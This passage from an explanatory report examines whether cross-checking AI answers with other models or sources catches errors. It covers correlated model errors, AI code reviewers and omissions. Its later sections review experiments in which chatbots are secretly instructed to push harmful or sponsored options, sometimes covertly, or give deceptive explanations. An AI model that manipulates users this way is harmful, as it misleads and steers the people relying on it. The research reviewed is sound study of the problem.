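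Changing a question can expose errors that repeating it would miss. When Ding reordered the answer options, the smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, got 29% of the questions right, down from 50%. The test had only 48 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but some of the model's apparent confidence seems to have come from the order of the options.

A user can also ask about the opposite claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If a model accepts both, a user can tell that it is wrong about one of them without knowing the answer. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers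 were consistent.

Asking a different model to check the answer seems safer, and companies increasingly do this with code. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 fixes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. The reviewers could read the code and write their own tests, and each model worked at low, medium and high effort.

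Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the best result of any model. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers accepted 290 of 495 wrong fixes (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). The stronger tests indicated that 16.7% of fixes for the web framework in the study were wrong. If the reviewers screened fixes with that share of errors, about 11% of the ones they approved would still be wrong.

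Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures. The labels are a bigger concern, because for 32 of the 55 fixes labeled wrong, the problem report may not have required the behavior that the stronger test checked. A reviewer could reasonably have approved some of those fixes.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a similar experience among students in a software engineering course. Some also used AI for the checking, but found that the models "kept giving similar answers".

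### Why independence matters

Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and a user compares each one with a second source. If the second source repeats the assistant's error 10% of the time, 10 wrong answers pass the check, and if it repeats the error 60% of the time, 60 pass. The user does the same work in both cases, and agreement between the sources looks equally reassuring.

A figure of 60% does appear in research on AI models, but it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong option at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures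 were 42% and 13%.

These percentages leave out the questions on which the second model was right and would have exposed the error. To find out how many errors pass the check, one has to include them:

errors repeated = share of the first model's errors on which the second is also wrong × share of those on which it gives the same wrong answer

If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors.

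Ding's study gives a rough estimate of how often real models share an error. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of 46 science questions that three Claude models also answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 10 of the same wrong answers (about 42% of GPT-4.1's errors), and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 6 (about 25%). The questions were few and unusually hard. Some of their official answers may also be wrong, so two models that appear to share an error may both be right.

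#### Error rates and correlation

For claims that a model simply accepts or rejects, Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula:

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means the errors are independent. With equal error rates, a ρ of 1 means the models always err together. If both models have the same error rate p, dividing by p gives the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats:

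share repeated = p + ρ(1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose weights are public and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their written judgments.

| Error rate of each model | Errors repeated if independent | Errors repeated if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 47.5% |

If two accurate models make errors independently, they rarely make the same mistake. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the second model repeats at least a quarter of the first one's errors, however accurate both are. Better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will pass the check than the user might expect.

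The second model still helps. Suppose both models are wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, equally often in each direction. With independent errors, about 1% of the answers they agree on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.25, about 4% would be wrong, still much better than 10%. In that case, the models would disagree on 13.5% of questions, and the user would have to settle those some other way.

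#### Models from different companies

People who want an independent second opinion often choose a model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues found that this made little difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim. They compared models from the same family and from different families, using judgments read from the models' internal activity rather than their text. The correlation between models fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

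Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing the right pair matters far more than choosing a different brand. In the formula, a higher p₂ can cancel out the benefit of a lower ρ, so a less accurate second model can be a poor choice even if its errors are more independent.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Gorbett and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

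Disagreement between models may be more useful than their vote. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so for about five in six of its errors, another model gave the correct answer. A lawyer who checked the statute whenever any model disagreed could therefore catch most of the best model's mistakes, but would also check many answers that were already right.

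### Why sources share errors

Models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data. The Colombian researchers attribute many of the shared errors to attractive wrong options that reflect a common misconception. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size.

In the set of 71 models, accuracy had a larger effect on shared errors than company did. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while agreement rose by more than 5 points with a one standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. More accurate models may share errors because the questions they still get wrong have the most tempting wrong answers. If the pattern continues, the most accurate models, which people would most like to use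 as checkers, will also be the least independent.

A user who pastes the same question into two assistants gives both any false assumption it contains, so both can make the same error. If an employee asks how much notice a contract requires but attaches last year's contract, every model that reads it correctly will give the same outdated answer. Two assistants that search the web may also open the same page. A colleague who reads the AI's answer before forming an opinion provides a less independent check than one who starts from the documents.

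A user can judge whether a second source is independent by asking where it got the information and whether it would still give the same answer if the first source were wrong. A fresh calculation from the original invoices would not repeat the first source's error, but a second model summarizing the first model's report probably would.

### Errors that are hardest to find

Most checks start from what the answer contains, so they are poor at catching omissions. A reader can compare every sentence with the source, find them all correct and still not notice that the answer leaves out a drug allergy. *For the record* makes the same point about clinical notes, where reviewers have to recognize that something is missing rather than correct existing text.

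Omissions also seem to be common in AI drafts. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. AI-written replies often skipped follow-up questions that a doctor would have asked. A doctor who checks only the statements in such a reply may find nothing to correct. Deciding what a good reply needs before reading the draft would probably work better, as would checking that the draft covers each important point in the source.

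The same sentence-by-sentence check can miss wrong emphasis. A summary of a contract might describe ten clauses accurately but give the heavy penalty for late delivery half a line at the end. A reader who compared it with the contract would find every statement correct. To notice the problem, the reader has to judge how much each clause matters, and two competent lawyers may disagree about that. This also makes such errors difficult to plant and score in an experiment, so the case for counting them among the hardest errors to catch rests more on reasoning than on measured detection rates.

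Claims outside the checker's expertise are also hard to check because the checker may not recognize evidence of an error even when it is in plain view. The radiologists' results fit this, since the least experienced were wrong far more often after a bad suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, found that those with more training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias. But experience protects only partly, as more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

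AI reviewers have the same difficulty with rules that nobody has told them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests on short programs with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including a mistake in the leap-year rule. Another five programs broke conventions of a particular field. One scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, although either one should have been enough. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model reviewed the program.

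Five programs are too few for a reliable rate, but it is clear why a check can miss the bug. The maintenance program runs without faults and looks sensible, so someone who didn't know the rule wouldn't find the bug by reading the code carefully or running an ordinary test. A second model that lacks the rule will also approve the program. The checker needs the written maintenance requirements or help from someone who works with them.

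## Whether cross-checking catches manipulated answers

A manipulated answer is one that someone, or the AI system itself, has falsified or slanted to steer the user. For example, a company might pay for a chatbot to recommend its products, or an outsider might alter a document that an assistant relies on. Reviewers can also miss errors that nobody tried to hide, such as a bug they could spot only if they knew the relevant aircraft maintenance rule.

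Researchers have often measured how much manipulated answers influence people, but seldom whether people catch them by checking. Most of the experiments gave participants little to check the answers against, and the participants were mainly students or members of the public, not people doing their jobs.

### How manipulation differs from a mistake

Some accidental errors leave a clue, but someone who manipulates an answer has a reason to avoid leaving one. In the cost-benefit formula, manipulation lowers d, the chance that a check finds the problem, while the user's estimate of p stays low because nothing looks wrong. Manipulation can also raise L, the loss, because manipulated answers about suppliers push every purchase toward the same company, while accidental errors might favor different ones.

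In the invented example below, a worker asks an assistant to compare suppliers A and B, and someone wants A to win.

| Kind of manipulation | What the answer contains | Step at which the user fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible false statement | B's warranty lasts one year (it lasts three) | Doubt, because nothing looks wrong |
| True but selected facts | B's late deliveries, but not A's | Successful check, because every statement is true |
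| Altered source | An accurate quotation from a price list that someone has changed | Successful check, because the source agrees with the answer |

A worker who looks up B's warranty can easily spot the false statement. If the answer gives only selected facts, the worker can doubt it, confirm every sentence and still choose the wrong supplier. If the source itself has been altered, the worker who opens it will find that it supports the answer.

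Manipulation also makes it harder to decide which answers to check. Suppose one of 100 answers is wrong, and a worker has time to check 20 and picks those that look odd. If the error is accidental, it might have a 60% chance of being among the 20. A manipulated answer that looks like all the others has a 20% chance, and one that looks more convincing than the others has a lower chance. Picking answers at random would keep the chance at 20%, however convincing the manipulated answer was.

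### Planted errors in a quiz, a summary and a trip plan

Most experiments plant errors that imitate accidental ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the same aim in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, but they instructed their chatbot to stand by its false claims and justify them when users objected, which makes its answers closer to manipulated ones.

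The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, for three kinds of task, each limited to 15 minutes. In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong ranking, which participants could check only against their own knowledge. They also summarized a 700-word article about sneezing, with 11 altered facts planted in the chatbot's version. They could compare that version with the article but not search the web. For the third task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using suggestions that contained 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, and they could search the web.

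Liu and colleagues measured overreliance in the quiz by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. For the summary and the trip plan, they measured it by the share of planted errors that ended up in the final text. People ranked the survival items significantly worse with the chatbot.

A browser extension recorded scrolling, typing, copying and other actions. A program then sorted similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, into 154 groups. The researchers kept 54 that passed their consistency tests, and 18 of these were associated with significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers identified five patterns by reading typical sequences and participants' own accounts.

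| Behavior | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip plan | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip plan | Not seen | Read the task page before using the chatbot |
| Going back to the chatbot's answer | Quiz | For each item | Once, before ranking the items independently |
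| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Pausing, then questioning the chatbot | Quiz | Doubted the answer, asked about it and accepted it | Not seen |

Nine people paused and then questioned the chatbot. One of them wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that such people sensed a problem but failed to seek outside sources. However, the quiz didn't allow outside sources, so they could raise their doubts only with the chatbot.

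These correlations don't show that the behaviors protect anyone. Part of the link comes from the scoring, because people who paste the chatbot's text also paste its errors. Someone who wrote a very short summary would keep few of the 11 errors, even if they noticed none. Liu and colleagues add that time pressure, low motivation or lack of knowledge could produce the same behavior. Each person also supplied many overlapping stretches of activity with the same score, which can make a pattern look more certain than it is. To learn whether reading the task first helps, researchers would have to assign some people to do it.

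The trip plan was the only task in which participants could check the chatbot against the web. The researchers recorded when people switched to other tabs, but they don't report how many searched or whether those people kept fewer errors.

### Explanations for false claims

A false claim can be more convincing when it comes with reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI verdict and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling true statements false or false ones true. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

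Deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by about another 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by about another 0.7. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Honest verdicts probably agreed more often with people's first ratings, which would have left less to change.

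People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). Explanations that didn't logically support their verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines, much as contradictions exposed some wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This protects users only if the explanation is badly argued, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.

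Danry and colleagues told participants about the deception only at the end, and they didn't test a warning or measure how many participants had noticed it. The task also provided no second source. One of their trivia examples seems to be mislabeled as deceptive, since it explains that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, which is true. The results above come from the headlines, not the trivia.

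### Assistants with a hidden aim

An assistant has many chances to influence a decision during a conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 participants discuss three imaginary decisions with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The assistant was neutral in some groups and had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options in others.

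About 60% of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28% and 36%, one in its results and the other in its summary. For decisions about emotional problems, about 42% shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant and about 13% with the neutral one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological techniques did not lead to more harmful shifts.

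The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive. In comments on the purchases, 13% of those with the simpler manipulative assistant and 29% of those with the other version mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The second version led to about as many harmful choices as the simpler one, even though it aroused more suspicion. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Most people in every group found the assistant helpful.

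Participants couldn't look up reviews because the products had no names or brands. They had read a description of each option before the conversation, though, so they had some evidence to check the assistant's advice against. They received no warning, and the choices were imaginary. People might be more careful with their own money.

#### Sponsored recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a real reward. In it, 2,012 US e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, expecting to receive the one they picked. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

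| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

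Detection accuracy is the share of books participants named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. In the group with open promotion but no warning, 22.3% reported any bias. If promotion turned nobody away from sponsored books, it diverted about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book if they had used the search engine.

The warning and labels did not significantly change what people chose (p = 0.47). The standard errors are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 percentage points, so the warning may have helped a little. The researchers also tested it in a second study about two weeks later, so the comparison is less direct than one within a single experiment.

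False claims played only a small part. Fabricated claims were about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The strongest predictor of choosing a sponsored book was how much the chatbot played down the alternatives. The models generated their own wording in each conversation, so this link may not be causal. Still, it suggests that a person who checked each statement about the chosen book would usually have found nothing wrong.

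Looking up the other books might have worked better, but Salvi and colleagues had asked participants not to search the web. It is also unclear how many people made a bad choice. Participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. In the three groups whose chatbot promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned about the promotion.

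A more basic problem with disclosure is that people may not see it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that placed ads in its answers, with a disclosure modeled on the one in Google's search results. Of the participants shown the disclosure, 27 noticed it, 4 clicked on it, and 29 did neither. Some participants did question the chatbot about the products it kept mentioning or asked it to leave them out.

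### Slanted writing assistants

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views moved toward the assistant's position, as also happened in an earlier experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023).

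The shift in users' views was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. An employer who measured reliance by counting accepted suggestions would have recorded none for these people. Most participants were unaware of the bias, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

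Cross-checking would have been difficult here because whether felons should vote is not a fact that someone can look up. A worker who writes a policy recommendation with such an assistant could verify every figure and still adopt the assistant's view.

### Noticing and warnings

People who notice bias in an AI's answers may still be influenced by it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants who correctly detected a chatbot's political bias were not influenced significantly less than those who missed it. There was some evidence that participants who knew more about AI were influenced less.

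In one experiment, a warning did weaken a chatbot's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on 2,144 Americans who discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. They all held a view that conflicted with the consensus among economists, and ChatGPT was told to change their minds while staying truthful. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data leaned toward the political party they opposed.

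That warning gave people a personal reason for distrust, which a "Sponsored" label may not do. But this chatbot was supposed to be truthful, so the warning made people resist arguments that were probably sound. This shows that a warning can increase suspicion, but not that it helps people tell manipulated answers from honest ones. A correction that names the misleading claims, like the one Spearing and colleagues tested, helps more with that, but someone has to find the claims first.

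| Study | Whether participants noticed | Other sources | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Some expressed doubts | Web search for the trip plan only | Not tested |
| Danry and colleagues | Not measured | None provided | Not tested |
| Sabour and colleagues | 8% to 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive | Descriptions of the options | Not tested |
| Salvi and colleagues | 22% reported bias during open promotion without a warning | Participants asked not to search the web | No significant effect on choices |
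| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Most did not | Opinions, with no right answer to look up | No reduction in the shift |

### Altered source material

If someone has altered the evidence, reading more of it can make a person's judgment worse. *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025) includes a small test with 20 people and ten items of misinformation. Participants judged claims before and after reading evidence that the researchers had polluted with AI-generated material. Of the initially correct judgments about misinformation, 42% became wrong after participants read the evidence.

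The researchers asked participants to judge whether each piece of evidence was authentic, so participants had reason to be suspicious. They still recognized only 30% of the AI-written texts, compared with 74% of the AI-generated visual material. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had so few participants and claims.

An AI model may be no better at noticing false material. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI agents that do research on their own and could find both a genuine dataset and a fabricated one. The agents retrieved the fabricated data in 84% of runs, and in about half of all runs the final report presented the false findings without a caveat. Some agents questioned the methods behind the genuine data while accepting the fabricated data. Changing the agents' instructions affected which dataset they found, but not whether they recognized the false one.

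If a worker asks a second agent to repeat the first one's research, both may find the same dataset and agree. The experiment didn't test this, but individual agents failed often enough that agreement between two would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a related limit in an automated checker for assistants that retrieve documents before they answer. The checker missed some altered documents no matter how the researchers adjusted it, because detecting them required knowledge from outside the collection. It also raised false alarms when a harmless question happened to retrieve an altered document. The test used only 15 altered samples per run. The alterations followed simple rules, so more carefully altered documents might be harder to catch.

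A worker who checks an answer faces the same limit. If someone has changed a price list in the company's shared folder, comparing the assistant's answer with that list won't reveal the change, and neither will asking another assistant that reads the same folder. The worker would need to find a copy from elsewhere or ask the supplier for the price.

### What a cross-check can catch

A cross-check can catch a false statement in a manipulated answer if the second source is independent. It does little to expose an answer that misleads by selecting true facts, and it fails when both sources draw on the same altered material. These conclusions rest partly on inference, because no study seems to have tested whether workers' own cross-checks catch manipulated answers.

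The trivia experiment that Yazan and colleagues ran with members of the public comes closest to testing what happens when people are free to check answers as they choose. Only 13% of participants neither consulted a source nor asked the chatbot a further question, yet opening web pages was not linked to higher accuracy. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and chat, also found no evidence that more extensive verification led to more correct answers, particularly on the harder tasks.

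The chatbot's mistakes in the trivia experiment were also common in search results, so neither result shows that independent sources fail to catch errors. One question was which investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India. No firm had, but the chatbot named BlackRock. A participant who searched for BlackRock and India could easily find something that seemed to fit, but showing that no firm had made the commitment would take much more work.

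The trial of doctors in Pakistan came closest to testing whether professionals catch manipulated answers by cross-checking. The doctors did worse when given flawed suggestions, even though they had their usual resources. But the trial used false suggestions rather than selected true facts, and it didn't separate the doctors who checked the suggestions from those who didn't.

The findings on accidental errors should largely apply to deliberately false statements too. Checking B's own contract would reveal a wrong warranty period whether the assistant misread it or someone falsified the answer. The main difference is probably that fewer people would check, because a manipulated answer may give them less reason for doubt.

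The conclusion about selected facts rests mostly on the book experiment, where promotion worked with few made-up claims, and on reasoning about how checking one sentence at a time works. Deciding what the answer needs to cover before reading it could help, as with accidental omissions. A worker choosing between suppliers could list the important criteria, then look up both suppliers on each one. That would reveal A's late deliveries as well as B's, but researchers have yet to compare this approach with checking the answer sentence by sentence.
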